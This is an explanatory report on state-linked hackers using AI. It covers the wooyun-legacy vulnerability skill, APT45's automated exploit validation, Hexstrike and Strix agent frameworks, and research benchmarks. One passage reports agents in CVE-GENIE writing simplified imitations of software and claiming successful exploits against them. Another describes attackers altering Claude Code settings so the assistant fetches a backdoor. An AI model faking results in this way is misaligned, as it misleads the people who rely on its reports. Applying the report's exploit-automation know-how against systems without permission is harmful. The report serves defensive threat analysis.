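A user can give a model new knowledge by putting reference material in its input, which an expert persona doesn't do. GTIG wrote in its May report that hackers had experimented with wooyun-legacy, a free plugin that supplies such material to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The plugin draws on tens of thousands of flaws that Chinese researchers reported to the website WooYun between 2010 and 2016.

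GTIG calls this a more sophisticated technique than the personas UNC2814 used. The plugin's author, who goes by tanweai, writes more modestly on the project's website, *WooYun Legacy*, that Claude already knows how to test for these flaws and that the plugin mainly adds real cases and statistics to its reports.

### WooYun and its white hats

Fang Xiaodun, a former head of security at the search company Baidu, founded WooYun in 2010, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2016). Its members were white hats, hackers who look for flaws so that companies can fix them. Lin and McFarland (2016), in *Are China's 'Ethical Hackers' Cyber Heroes or Criminals?*, put their number at nearly 5,000. Companies that joined WooYun signed an agreement letting white hats test their systems, and some offered cash prizes. White hats reported the flaws they found to WooYun, and the companies could then repair them.

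It is less clear how much WooYun made public. A source quoted by Hong Kong Free Press said the site published a report only if the affected company refused to claim it. *Dark Times Ahead for Chinese White Hats* (Davidson, 2016) says members published proofs of concept there and compares the site to a security conference. One flaw from October 2015 could have exposed the data of 500 million users of the email provider NetEase.

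The agreements did not reliably protect the white hats. In December 2015 Yuan Wei, who ran information security for a home-appliance retailer, reported a flaw in the dating website Jiayuan. The company fixed it and thanked him. In January its parent company told the police that somebody had stolen private information from more than 4,000 accounts, beginning on the day Yuan ran his test. Lin and McFarland reported that server logs recorded an SQL injection attack that had read 932 pieces of data. Police arrested Yuan in March, although his family said WooYun had sent them proof that Jiayuan had authorised such testing. Jiayuan's chief executive said the company couldn't tell whether the attacker and the white hat were the same person. It is similarly difficult for Gemini to distinguish APT31 from the hospital's penetration tester.

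WooYun went offline on 19 July 2016. A notice the next day promised that it would return after an upgrade, but it never did. Hong Kong Free Press, citing one unnamed source quoted by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, reported that police had taken away about ten senior members, including Fang, without specific charges. The source also said that WooYun's members had shut the site down themselves to reduce their risk. Davidson treats the detentions as fact and adds that WooYun declined to comment because of an ongoing official investigation, which it said had nothing to do with Yuan. The detentions are therefore plausible, but neither account establishes what the police suspected Fang of or what happened to him afterwards.

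Chinese law on reporting flaws then became stricter. In 2016 legislators were reviewing a draft Cybersecurity Law that would criminalise security research and disclosure outside state rules, according to Davidson. Since September 2021, regulations have required companies that make network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The regulations also restrict researchers from publishing details before a patch exists and forbid them to give unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

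Nobody could easily build a public archive like WooYun's in China today, but the state receives a steady supply of reports on new flaws, presumably including some that customers can't yet patch. If state hackers see these reports, as critics outside China fear, they have much newer information than anything in wooyun-legacy.

### What the plugin contains

SourcePulse's *wooyun-legacy*, an entry in a directory of open-source projects, credits the plugin to Tanwei Security Lab. The plugin's exact release date is unclear, but Vibe Index's *vuln-analysis-expert*, a listing for one part of the project, dates the last update to 23 January 2026, so the plugin was available more than three months before Google's report.

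The larger version contains 88,636 cases, and GTIG's "over 85,000" is presumably the same number rounded down. The cases fill 86 megabytes, or about two million lines of text, and fall into 15 types of vulnerability. According to SourcePulse, the most common types are SQL injection (27%) and command execution (19%).

These percentages are not very reliable. The security firm Trail of Bits has its own edition based on the same 88,636 cases. Its main file, *WooYun Vulnerability Analysis Knowledge Base*, lists only 6,826 cases of command execution, or about 8%. Whoever sorted the cases must have defined the types differently. The discrepancy hardly matters to a hacker looking for ideas, but it should worry anyone who cites the plugin's statistics.

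The project's website now reports only 22,132 cases, which tanweai describes as flaws in business logic. The term usually means a mistake in the rules a program enforces, such as who may read a document or how much a customer has to pay. The missing permission check in Papershelf is an example. tanweai uses the term broadly to include default passwords and leaked personal data. GTIG doesn't say which version the hackers tried, although the number of cases it gives fits the larger version.

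### How Claude Code reads it

Claude Code loads the plugin as a skill. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a folder containing a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. The software around the model, known as the harness, finds the skill and puts the relevant text into the model's input without changing the model itself.

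Suppose a Papershelf programmer asks Claude Code to check the preview page for security problems. At first, the model has seen only a short description of each installed skill. Because the description of wooyun-legacy mentions code review, the model opens its SKILL.md file, which points to six guides on subjects such as authorisation and payments. It reads the authorisation guide, then checks the preview page. If it needs more detail, it can open one of eight longer manuals. It opens the case files only when it needs particular cases, and it can search them for a word instead of reading them in full.

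A model could not process all 86 million bytes at once. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Li and colleagues estimate four bytes per token, which gives 21.5 million tokens. The true number could be several million higher or lower, partly because the cases come from a Chinese website and Chinese text divides into tokens differently.

*Revisiting Vul-RAG* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer, 2026) tested models with input limits of up to 262,144 tokens. The knowledge base is 82 times that size. Even a model with a million-token limit could take in less than a twentieth of it, and would then have no room for the code it was supposed to check.

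| Material | Size | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Larger knowledge base | 86 MB | 21.5 million |
| Current full version | 71 MB | 17.8 million |
| Current small version | 432 KB | 108,000 |
| Case indexes in the small version | 60 KB | 15,000 |
| Median SKILL.md file | 4.8 KB | 1,200 |

Somebody therefore has to condense the material beforehand. In the larger version, each case averages 970 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph. The small version replaces 71 megabytes of case files with 60 kilobytes of indexes. So in ordinary use, the model mostly reads advice drawn from the cases, such as a list of things to check on a payment page, and few of the cases themselves.

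### The half-yuan subscription

tanweai's main example is the film website M1905, where somebody bought a subscription worth 2,588 yuan for half a yuan. An attack of this kind exploits a server that trusts the price in the customer's order. When the customer clicks "buy", the browser sends the server an order that includes the price, and the customer changes this to 0.50 on the way. The server asks the payment service to collect half a yuan. The customer pays, the server sees a completed payment, and the subscription starts. To prevent this, the programmer should have made the server look up the price itself.

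Like the flaw in Papershelf, this mistake would probably get past a traditional scanner, because 0.50 is a valid number and the payment is real. Such tricks probably appear many times in a language model's training data, but in a large program the model may focus on more obvious dangers.

In-context learning, in which material in a model's input changes its answers without retraining, might help here. A model that has just read about several customers who set their own prices is more likely to check where the price comes from in another shop's code. The effect lasts only while the material remains in the input. Because a skill consists of ordinary files, a user can give the same material to a different company's model.

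GTIG says the plugin works this way and helps a model notice logic flaws it might otherwise "fail to prioritize". This claim is fairly modest, because it concerns where the model looks more than what it can understand. But GTIG does not report testing it.

### Tests with summaries of old flaws

The closest published test of the idea, *Vul-RAG* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2024), used flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each pair in the test consisted of a function (a short section of a program) with a known vulnerability and the same function after the patch. The two often differed by only a few words, so a model could not do well just by recognising code that looked dangerous.

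The researchers first had a model summarise old flaws, including what the code was for, what had gone wrong and how the programmers had fixed it. For each new function, their system then retrieved up to ten summaries of flaws in similar code, and GPT-4 considered them one at a time. If the function had the same problem and lacked the fix, the system called it vulnerable. Du and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods on 592 pairs:

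| What GPT-4 received | Functions judged correctly | Pairs with both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The function alone | 49% | 5% |
| The function and similar old code | 50% | 1% |
| The function and summaries of old flaws | 61% | 21% |

The summaries clearly helped, while similar old code did not. This somewhat supports tanweai's decision to put condensed advice ahead of the case files.

The last column makes GPT-4 look worse than it was. Flipping a coin for every function would get 25% of the pairs right, but would also get both functions wrong in another 25%. With the summaries, GPT-4 usually gave both functions in a pair the same answer. The two scores imply that when its answers differed, they were almost always right.

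Kaniewski and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with open-weight models and 586 pairs. At best, a model got 29% of the pairs right, and newer or larger models did little better than older or smaller ones. Access-control flaws, the kind most like Papershelf's, were generally the easiest. The best models got 55% of the access-control pairs right, though there were only 31.

The researchers concluded that better models alone do not substantially improve the results. This may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Nearly all the models they tested had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and all of them relied on summaries written by GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards. The researchers suggest that poor summaries may have limited the results. No model was tested without the summaries, so the experiment cannot show how much each one gained from them.

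Vul-RAG had an advantage over wooyun-legacy because its summaries described mistakes in source code and came from the same program as the functions it was checking. WooYun's white hats often tested websites from the outside. The plugin's case files include titles, frequently attacked parameters and fragments of attack code, which probably help more with probing a live website than with recognising the faulty line in its code.

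### Do skills improve an agent's work?

Li and colleagues tested skills more broadly, giving AI agents 87 tasks in eight fields, with and without skills that people had written and selected for the test. The skills contained general expertise but no answers to the tasks. They raised the average success rate across 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%.

In cybersecurity the rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%, but that field had only seven tasks. The skills raised success on an intrusion-detection task from zero to 81.5%, while results on a task involving Suricata, a network-monitoring program, got slightly worse. Finding intruders in records of network traffic is quite different from finding flaws in code. The study is good evidence that a skill can help an agent with security work, but weaker evidence that any particular security skill will help.

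Compact skills raised the success rate by 19 percentage points and standard-length skills raised it by 21.5, but comprehensive documentation raised it by only 0.7. A model that read a large part of wooyun-legacy for every task would probably gain little. The three-layer structure is a sensible way to avoid this, provided the model opens the right files.

Agents that had to write their own skills first did worse than agents with no skills, partly because some of what they wrote was wrong but stated with confidence. This evidence suggests that a hacker can't just ask a model to produce the expertise it lacks, and that an archive of real cases has some value as a starting point.

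These gains may be larger than a typical user would see, because the benchmark supplied agents with good skills matched to the tasks. In ordinary use, an agent has to choose from whatever skills its user has installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes to measure this difference. Li and colleagues also did not compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the improvement may have come from the longer input.

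### The author's own tests of wooyun-legacy

tanweai has tested the plugin itself. The project's website reports 12 tasks that Claude did with and without it, covering all six areas of the current version. The answers had to meet 72 requirements in total. Claude met all 72 with the plugin and 47 without it, which at first looks like a large improvement.

But 24 of the requirements were to cite WooYun cases or statistics, and Claude met none of those without the plugin. Of the 48 requirements about the security work itself, it met all 48 with the plugin and 47 without. So nearly all of the improvement came from requirements to include information that the plugin contains.

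The plugin may still help find flaws. Claude already met 98% of the security requirements, so the tests left almost no room for improvement, and harder ones might have shown a benefit. A weaker model might also gain more than Claude did. The website doesn't mention any test of how many unknown flaws Claude found in a large program, which would matter most to a hacker. No independent researcher appears to have published such a test.

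Still, the results don't fit GTIG's description well. If the plugin regularly led Claude to logic flaws it would otherwise have missed, its author would have good reason to say so. Instead, the website recommends it for making reports more convincing to managers, who apparently pay more attention to examples of real companies losing money.

### Ten-year-old flaws and newer models

The newest WooYun cases are ten years old. Most of the companies have presumably fixed the individual flaws, and some of the software has disappeared. The *WooYun Vulnerability Analysis Knowledge Base* includes tricks for IIS 6.0, a Microsoft web server from 2003. SQL injection, the largest category, is easier to avoid now because modern programming tools can keep a visitor's text separate from database instructions.

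tanweai answers that mistakes in business logic change more slowly than technology, and this seems right. A programmer in 2026 can trust a submitted price just as easily as one in 2012. The website admits that the plugin has little on newer technology such as cloud-based applications. It is also strongest on Chinese systems, including the payment services Alipay and WeChat Pay and the office software of government departments. That suits a Chinese penetration tester better than a spy interested in an American ministry or a European manufacturer.

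Improvements in AI models are probably a bigger problem for the plugin. A model that already knows the common mistakes gains little from a list of them. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 45.7% of tasks without skills and gained 8.4 percentage points with them, while the weaker GLM 5.1 started at 32.7% and gained 25.7. The pattern isn't consistent, since GPT-5.5 had the highest starting score and still gained almost 16 points. Skills may continue to help strong models with unusual procedures or facts they don't know. But these models already know that a customer might change a price, and a hacker with access to one would probably do better to spend the time giving it more of the target's code.

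### Its legitimate users

Most people who install wooyun-legacy probably have ordinary reasons. tanweai suggests using it to test online shops, check which users can see whose data, and train programmers. The licence allows security research, education and authorised testing. skills.sh's *wooyun-legacy* (2026) lists 106 installations of the Trail of Bits edition, which it first recorded on 28 February 2026.

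Trail of Bits includes the plugin in a collection of skills that its staff have reviewed. The firm started the collection to keep employees from installing unreviewed plugins, some of which had contained backdoors, according to Vibed Lab's *trailofbits/skills-curated*. GTIG's May report also describes malicious packages posing as skills for the agent tool OpenClaw. A reviewed copy of wooyun-legacy is therefore useful even to someone who could download the original.

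The Trail of Bits edition says that users need written permission to test a system. It also lists jobs the skill is unsuitable for, including router testing and reverse engineering. UNC2814's work on TP-Link firmware would fall under both.

Snyk's *wooyun-legacy* (2026), an automated audit by a software security company, reached a very different verdict, failing the edition with a "critical" risk rating on the day skills.sh first listed it. The audit flagged detailed instructions for breaking into servers, stealing passwords and keeping access afterwards. Penetration testers expect such instructions, though they would be alarming in a skill unrelated to security. Trail of Bits seems to have considered whether the skill would harm the person installing it, while Snyk also considered what that person might do to others.

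### Who tried it, and what is missing

GTIG does not name the hackers who tried the plugin, and says only that "threat actors" experimented with it. The Decoder's *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack* mentions the plugin directly after Chinese and North Korean state hackers, so a reader could easily conclude that Google had linked it to a particular state. GTIG's report is partly responsible, because the passage comes under a heading about state-sponsored hackers and the introduction says that hackers linked to the two countries used specialised security datasets. GTIG therefore probably means people with state links. Chinese hackers would be the most likely to know about WooYun, but that is a guess, and anyone else could use a model to read the Chinese material.

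The hackers' choice of model is also uncertain. GTIG describes other Chinese groups using tools to obtain or share AI accounts, including Claude accounts, but does not say whether these hackers used Claude or how they got access to it. Li and colleagues ran skills in Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant, so the hackers could have given the files to Gemini. That would explain how Google came to see the experiment. GTIG might equally have found a copy of the plugin on a server the hackers used, in which case it may know little more than that they downloaded it. It does not report what code they examined with the plugin or whether they found any flaws.

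## APT45: thousands of prompts about known vulnerabilities

GTIG did not name the hackers who tried wooyun-legacy, but its May report did name North Korea's APT45, whose prompts concerned vulnerabilities that already had CVE numbers. Such vulnerabilities can be dangerous even though they are not zero-days. US prosecutors say APT45 has broken into military networks through flaws that its victims could have patched.

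### Who APT45 is

Mandiant's report *APT45* (Long, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) traces the group's activity back to at least 2009. The group first spied on government agencies and defence companies, and later also targeted banks, medical research and nuclear facilities, including India's Kudankulam power plant in 2019. In 2020 it targeted the crop science division of a multinational company, possibly because North Korean harvests had suffered after the border closed during the pandemic. Mandiant calls the group "moderately sophisticated" and has high confidence that it works for the North Korean state. Mandiant has moderate confidence that the group belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's military intelligence agency.

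Governments and other companies usually call the group Andariel. Mandiant listed Andariel under the provisional label UNC614 in 2023, a year before it introduced the name APT45. The US government treats APT45 and Andariel as the same group. Mandiant says only that others have reported APT45's activity under the name Andariel, so the two labels may not cover exactly the same hackers.

The difference matters most for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment. In July 2024 a grand jury in Kansas charged a North Korean, Rim Jong Hyok, with helping to extort American hospitals using ransomware called Maui. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Government Hacker Charged for Involvement in Ransomware Attacks*, the hackers laundered the ransoms and used the proceeds to rent servers for spying. In at least one case, somebody withdrew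 the money from a cash machine in China, next to the bridge to Sinuiju, North Korea. The victims of the spying allegedly included two US Air Force bases, NASA's inspector general, and defence contractors in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information on Rim.

These are allegations, but American, South Korean and British agencies made similar claims on the day prosecutors announced the charges. Their joint advisory, CISA's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* (2024), says that part of the group works from Sinuiju and that the group sometimes spied on a victim and attacked it with ransomware on the same day. Mandiant was more cautious, with moderate confidence that APT45 had developed ransomware. It could not confirm that the group had used any, because it only suspected that the hackers behind the ransomware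 attacks belonged to APT45. The governments may have had evidence that Mandiant lacked.

The Justice Department says Andariel got into networks through known flaws that the victims hadn't patched, such as Log4Shell, which is in a logging component that many programs use. CISA adds that the hackers research new CVEs as they appear in the US government's public database, and lists 45 that they had looked into. These include a flaw in a TP-Link product and a flaw in Barracuda's email security appliance that suspected Chinese hackers had used as a zero-day to break into hundreds of organisations. CISA's advisory doesn't mention AI, so the group was apparently doing this work without it less than two years before Google's report.

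### What Google saw

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) gives APT45 only two sentences. It observed the group sending thousands of repetitive prompts that "recursively analyze different CVEs and validate PoC exploits". GTIG says this results in a more robust arsenal of exploits that would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance". This assessment is at least partly a judgement, because GTIG doesn't say how many working exploits the group had or whether it used any of them.

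"Recursively" probably means that the answer to one prompt shaped the next. For example, a model's analysis of a CVE entry might show that the attack works only if a certain setting is on. The next prompt would then be a question about which versions have that setting on by default. A short program can send such prompts unattended, and GTIG presents APT45's prompts as evidence of automation.

What GTIG means by "validate" is less clear. The model may have read a PoC and judged whether it looked correct. Or the hackers may have run the PoC on a test machine and asked the model to interpret the result, which would be much better evidence that the exploit works. GTIG does not say whether APT45 was among the hackers it saw trying out vulnerable test systems.

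GTIG does not name the model either. Gemini is the obvious guess, but that is all it is.

The Korea Herald also wrote that North Korean and Chinese hackers wanted AI to detect "previously unknown" vulnerabilities. That description fits UNC2814's router research better than APT45's prompts, which were about known vulnerabilities. Studying an old flaw can lead to a new one, for instance when programmers fixed one page but missed another with the same mistake, but GTIG does not report that APT45 was looking for such cases.

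### From a CVE entry to a tested exploit

A CVE entry is mainly a warning to the people who run the software. In the entry for Papershelf, they might read only that versions before 2.4 let visitors read documents without permission. The entry would not include a copy of the old version, installation instructions, or a way to tell whether an attack had worked.

Somebody has to supply all of this before they can call an exploit tested. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built a system of AI agents called CVE-GENIE that does the job in four stages, much as a human researcher would:

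1. Collect the vulnerable version, the security advisory, the patch and any published PoC.
2. Install the vulnerable version, along with whatever else it needs to run.
3. Write an exploit, or adapt the published PoC, and try it.
4. Write a separate test that confirms the result.

For Papershelf, the test could put a private document containing a random number on the server, run the exploit without logging in, and check whether the number appears in the output. If it does, the exploit has read the document, because nobody could guess the number.

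Much of the difficulty in reproducing a known vulnerability comes from installing the old software. The instructions may be wrong, or the program may need a component that has since changed, so a PoC that worked on its author's computer can fail on another. Before language models, a team of 43 people with security expertise spent more than 3,600 hours trying to reproduce 368 memory flaws in Linux software, or nearly ten hours per flaw. Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, report that the team could reproduce only 54.9% of them, largely because the vulnerability reports left out details about how to build and configure the software.

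This work is well suited to automation because it is repetitive, little is lost when an attempt fails, and a well-designed test gives a clear result without expert review. Many attempts can also run at the same time.

But language models sometimes produce exploits that only appear to work. When CVE-GENIE's agents could not install a program, they sometimes wrote a simplified imitation and attacked that instead. CVE-GENIE therefore uses other models, called critics, to inspect the agents' logs. Without the critics, false reproductions rose by 47%. If APT45 only asked a model whether each PoC was valid, a fair share of its PoCs may not work.

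### Hundreds of PoCs that did not work

An October 2026 case showed how useful reliable testing can be. Two flaws in PHP, which millions of websites use, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. According to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, somebody published a working attack tool called PHP2Shell, with a video guide, before a patch was available. The PHP developers released patches on 21 October.

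Hundreds of non-working proof-of-concept exploits then appeared online, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. GTIG complained of a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't", and security teams had to check each one.

The nature of the flaws helps explain why a useless PoC could look convincing. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) says that one arises when PHP runs out of memory while preparing a request, then cleans up the half-finished data as though it were valid. The other arises when data left over from one request affects a later request that the same process handles. An exploit has to put the server's memory into exactly the right state. A model can easily write a program that uses the right terms and sends plausible requests but never produces that state, and even an expert might have to run it to find out.

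Some attackers had working exploits. The security company Check Point reported attacks on its own gateways dating back to 30 October, in which intruders installed backdoors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). A hacker without a working exploit in late October had to sort through hundreds of bad proof-of-concept exploits while potential victims patched their systems. An automated test system could have run them all against an unpatched copy of PHP and kept only those that worked.

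The kind of work GTIG attributes to APT45 would probably help most here, although Help Net Security does not connect the group with the PHP attacks. Defenders can use the same methods. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, a researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found one of the PHP flaws, and the security company Wiz independently found both.

### How often AI agents succeed

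Ullah and colleagues gave CVE-GENIE 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, all in software with public source code. It reproduced 428 of them, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77. The advisories for more than half of those 428 contained no PoC, so the system did more than copy other people's exploits. It did best on libraries, which are components that programmers build into other software, reproducing 73% of their flaws. It reproduced 45% of the flaws in web applications and 18% of those in desktop programs.

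*FORGE* (2026) gives causes for most of the failures: 198 attempts ran out of time or money, 110 failed during installation, and 52 ended in other technical errors. CVE-GENIE stopped after 45 minutes or $5 per CVE, so a state group willing to spend more time or money could presumably succeed in some of these cases.

The researchers also took 15 CVEs that the system could reproduce reliably and removed some of the information. It reproduced 11 with the security advisory and any PoC removed, and 10 with the patch removed. With only the short CVE description it reproduced 9, though at greater cost. Keeping a PoC private therefore gives defenders limited protection once a patch is public. But this part of the study was small and used only easy cases.

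A single agent running OpenAI's o3 reproduced none of the same 15 cases, even though it had the same tools as the full system. Newer models soon did better. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a single agent the patches for 100 Linux kernel flaws and no internet access. Using GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent reproduced 56 of the flaws in one run, averaging 19 minutes each, and the total rose to 64 when the researchers repeated the failed attempts.

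But Pu and colleagues counted a kernel crash as a success. A crash shows that the PoC has reached a flaw. A spy wants control of the machine, and turning a crash into control can take much more work.

By June 2026, even a cheap model could do much of this. Nguyen and colleagues tested a small DeepSeek model on 110 CVEs that already had public proof-of-concept exploits. It reproduced 60 of the vulnerabilities, at an average of 73 cents per attempt. The researchers checked 12 of the 60 by hand and found them all genuine.

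Success rates depend heavily on the choice of flaws. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system reproduced 82.9% of the flaws in one collection and 54.3% in another. In the much harder *ReproBench* (2026), agents had to obtain the vulnerable software and get it running from scratch, and the targets included router software. Agents came close to full marks for success on the real target in only 11 of 150 combinations of CVE and model.

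The ReproBench result may be closer to what APT45 would experience, because CISA's list includes commercial products from Citrix, Fortinet and SonicWall, which are harder to obtain and install than an open-source library. But a state group can buy or steal a copy, and the best models of December 2026 are stronger than those in any of these studies.

### What a thousand CVEs might cost

The published results allow a rough estimate of what such work would cost. The last two columns of this table give illustrative figures for a group that tries 1,000 CVEs and does as well as the researchers did.

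| Study | CVEs tried | Reproduced | Average cost per CVE | Cost of 1,000 | Reproduced out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues | 841 | 428 | $2.77 | $2,770 | 509 |
| Pu and colleagues | 100 | 56 | $4.02 | $4,020 | 560 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 110 | 60 | $0.73 | $730 | 545 |

At Nguyen and colleagues' prices, each working PoC would cost about $1.34, including failed attempts. Their agent took 62 minutes per CVE, so 1,000 CVEs would take 43 days on one computer, or just over two days on 20. A person spending ten hours on each CVE would need about five working years. The cost of AI is therefore unlikely to stop any government, even if the true figure is ten times higher. The estimate leaves out the wages of the people who build and maintain the system, which would probably be the larger expense.

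Only some of 500 reproduced flaws would give a spy a way into a network. Of the 841 CVEs in Ullah and colleagues' study, 142 were cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. These can help steal someone's session but don't usually give control of the server. Other flaws only make a program crash. The hackers would also need to find victims who run the affected version and haven't patched it. If they focused on difficult targets and succeeded as rarely as the agents in ReproBench, 1,000 attempts might produce about 70 PoCs.

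The size of APT45's project is hard to judge from the phrase "thousands of prompts". In the same research, Nguyen and colleagues' agent called its model an average of 227 times per CVE. At that rate, 5,000 prompts would cover about 22 CVEs, fewer than the 45 that CISA listed in 2024. If APT45 instead asked one simple question about each CVE, the same number of prompts could cover thousands of CVEs, but without testing much.

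GTIG says the arsenal would be impractical to manage without AI. That is plausible if it contains hundreds of exploits, because somebody has to record which software versions each one affects and retest it when the software changes. The claim would be harder to accept for a few dozen exploits, because Andariel seems to have managed about that many without AI.

### MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's fake recruiters

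Google's later findings on North Korea concern a different use of AI. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, GTIG published a report on 16 November 2026 that covered MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a suspected North Korean cluster that had targeted cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe.

The hackers posed as recruiters, as UNC2970 had done, and used AI-generated photographs for their profiles. GTIG could confirm that the photographs were AI-generated because they carried SynthID, Google's invisible watermark for such content. The fake recruiters sent people to bogus websites for online meetings. Help Net Security reports that they used these sites to trick victims into running "diagnostic" scripts, which gave the hackers access.

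Once inside, the hackers changed the Claude Code settings in the company's code repositories. When a programmer started the assistant, it automatically downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME. Programmers expect a coding assistant to run commands and fetch files, so they may not have noticed the download. The hackers also created GitHub access tokens and named them after Microsoft Copilot, presumably so that an administrator would think they belonged to another AI tool.

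MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE used AI to deceive people and hid its malware in a popular AI tool. Neither step required the hackers to use a model to find a software flaw. North Korea's fake IT workers also use language models to write their CVs and sound convincing in interviews. Help Net Security does not mention APT45 or link it to MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Of the systems in the November report, exploit_agent most resembles APT45's work on known flaws. It turned newly released patches into attacks, but its configuration file contained comments in Russian.

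## Hexstrike and Strix: AI agents used against two targets in East Asia

GTIG's May report says hackers with suspected links to China used two open-source tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a "prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform". Both tools let a language model run security-testing programs and decide what to do with the results. GTIG cites the case as an example of hackers using a model to carry out parts of an attack as well as to give advice.

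GTIG describes the case in four sentences, without naming the actor, the two targets or the model behind the agents. The tools work with several models, so they don't reveal which one was used. GTIG also doesn't say when this happened, whether the agents found a flaw, or whether the actor broke into either target.

"Cybersecurity platform" is vague too. If the target sells security software, a spy might hack it to get into its customers' networks. If it collects vulnerability reports, as WooYun did, it may hold details of unpatched flaws.

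### How an agent framework works

An agent framework, or harness, passes a model's answers to other programs and returns the results to the model. The work can then continue without a person typing, whereas a chatbot stops after each answer until someone asks another question.

The user gives a goal, such as finding flaws in a certain website. The framework sends this to the model with a list of tools. The model drafts a plan and selects the first tool. The framework runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model then selects another step. This repeats until the model outputs that the goal has been reached, no options remain, or the user stops the process.

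Hexstrike connects models to more than 150 security programs, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of describing to a model what a program can do and how to call it. *PentestMCP* (2025) describes similar connections and notes that an agent built this way can add new tools while running. Hexstrike's users don't have to know the commands for each program, which may be why APT31 had tried it a few months earlier.

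In the East Asian case, GTIG says the agent switched on its own between two such programs, subfinder and httpx. Subfinder lists web addresses that belong to an organisation, and httpx checks which of them respond. Testers have long used a short script to run one after the other, so switching between them took little judgement. The agent may have made harder decisions that GTIG didn't describe.

The actor paired Hexstrike with Graphiti, a memory system. A long operation produces far more text than a model can read at once. iTnews reported that when a Chinese group used a framework called ARTEX in October 2026, its planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion. That would fill a one-million-token input 1,400 times, although much of it was presumably repeated material.

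Graphiti stores facts outside the model and records when each was true. For example, it might record that a server ran Papershelf 2.3 on Tuesday and 2.4 on Friday. An agent with only undated notes might keep attacking a flaw that the company had already patched.

Strix splits the search for flaws among several agents, each a model with its own instructions. Some agents look for possible flaws and others try to confirm them. GTIG says the actor used Strix to automate both steps.

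### One finding, from web address to confirmed flaw

Suppose the target is an office that uses Papershelf. Subfinder returns forty web addresses, and httpx gets a response from six of them. One shows a Papershelf login page, and the framework stores this in Graphiti. Based on the list, the model prioritizes the document server over the office's home page.

A Strix agent then tries the server's pages without logging in. Most require a password, but the preview page shows some text, so the agent reports a possible missing permission check. The finding could be wrong, because the office may have meant to publish that document.

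A second agent therefore looks for the same document on its normal page. If that page requires a password and the preview page doesn't, the flaw is real. The framework adds the result to the record, and the model uses it to plan its next step.

The tools may not have worked together this smoothly in the real case. GTIG says the actor used them at the same time, but does not say that the tools shared information. A person may have read Hexstrike's results and decided what to give Strix.

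### Scores on practice targets

Researchers often test such agents on a benchmark from the security company XBOW. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) describes it as 104 small web applications, each with a hidden piece of text called a flag. An agent can get the flag only by exploiting the application, so it can't score by reporting a flaw that doesn't exist.

*AWE* (2026) compared two agent systems on this benchmark. MAPTA, running on GPT-5, solved 76.9% of the challenges, averaging just over three minutes each. AWE, a more specialised system on a weaker model, solved 51.9% in under a minute each. Running the whole benchmark cost $21.38 with MAPTA and $7.73 with AWE.

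The agents scored high for very little money, but the test conditions favored them. Every application contained a flaw, and nobody was trying to stop the agents. An agent could also report ten flaws that didn't exist and still get full marks for finding the flag.

Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, also counted reported vulnerabilities that did not exist. They tested Strix, Claude Code and PentAGI, another open-source framework, on three deliberately vulnerable web applications in which experts had catalogued 108 flaws. The agents received only a web address and an instruction to find every vulnerability, and each combination of tool and model ran three times.

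No system found all the flaws in one run. When both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 95% of Strix's reports were correct, compared with 81% of Claude Code's. But Strix found fewer flaws than Claude Code or PentAGI. Combining Strix's three runs almost doubled the share of flaws it found, and its reports remained comparatively accurate.

Missing many flaws is a serious weakness for a company testing its own product, but it matters less to an intruder, who may need only one flaw and can run the search again. The intruder also benefits from accurate reports, because every false one leads to wasted attempts that somebody might notice. Strix was therefore a sensible choice for the actor in GTIG's case. Criminals have since used Strix and two other frameworks in a campaign that compromised at least 27 companies and stole more than 600,000 card records, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source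 AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026).

### Agents against professionals on a live network

The most realistic comparison took place on a university network of about 8,000 machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals to look for flaws in the network and gave several agent systems the same job. One was the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor hands tasks to other agents and a separate module checks their findings before submitting them. The table compares some results from the first ten hours.

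| Tester | Reports submitted | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 |
| Top-ranked professional | 13 | 13 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 |
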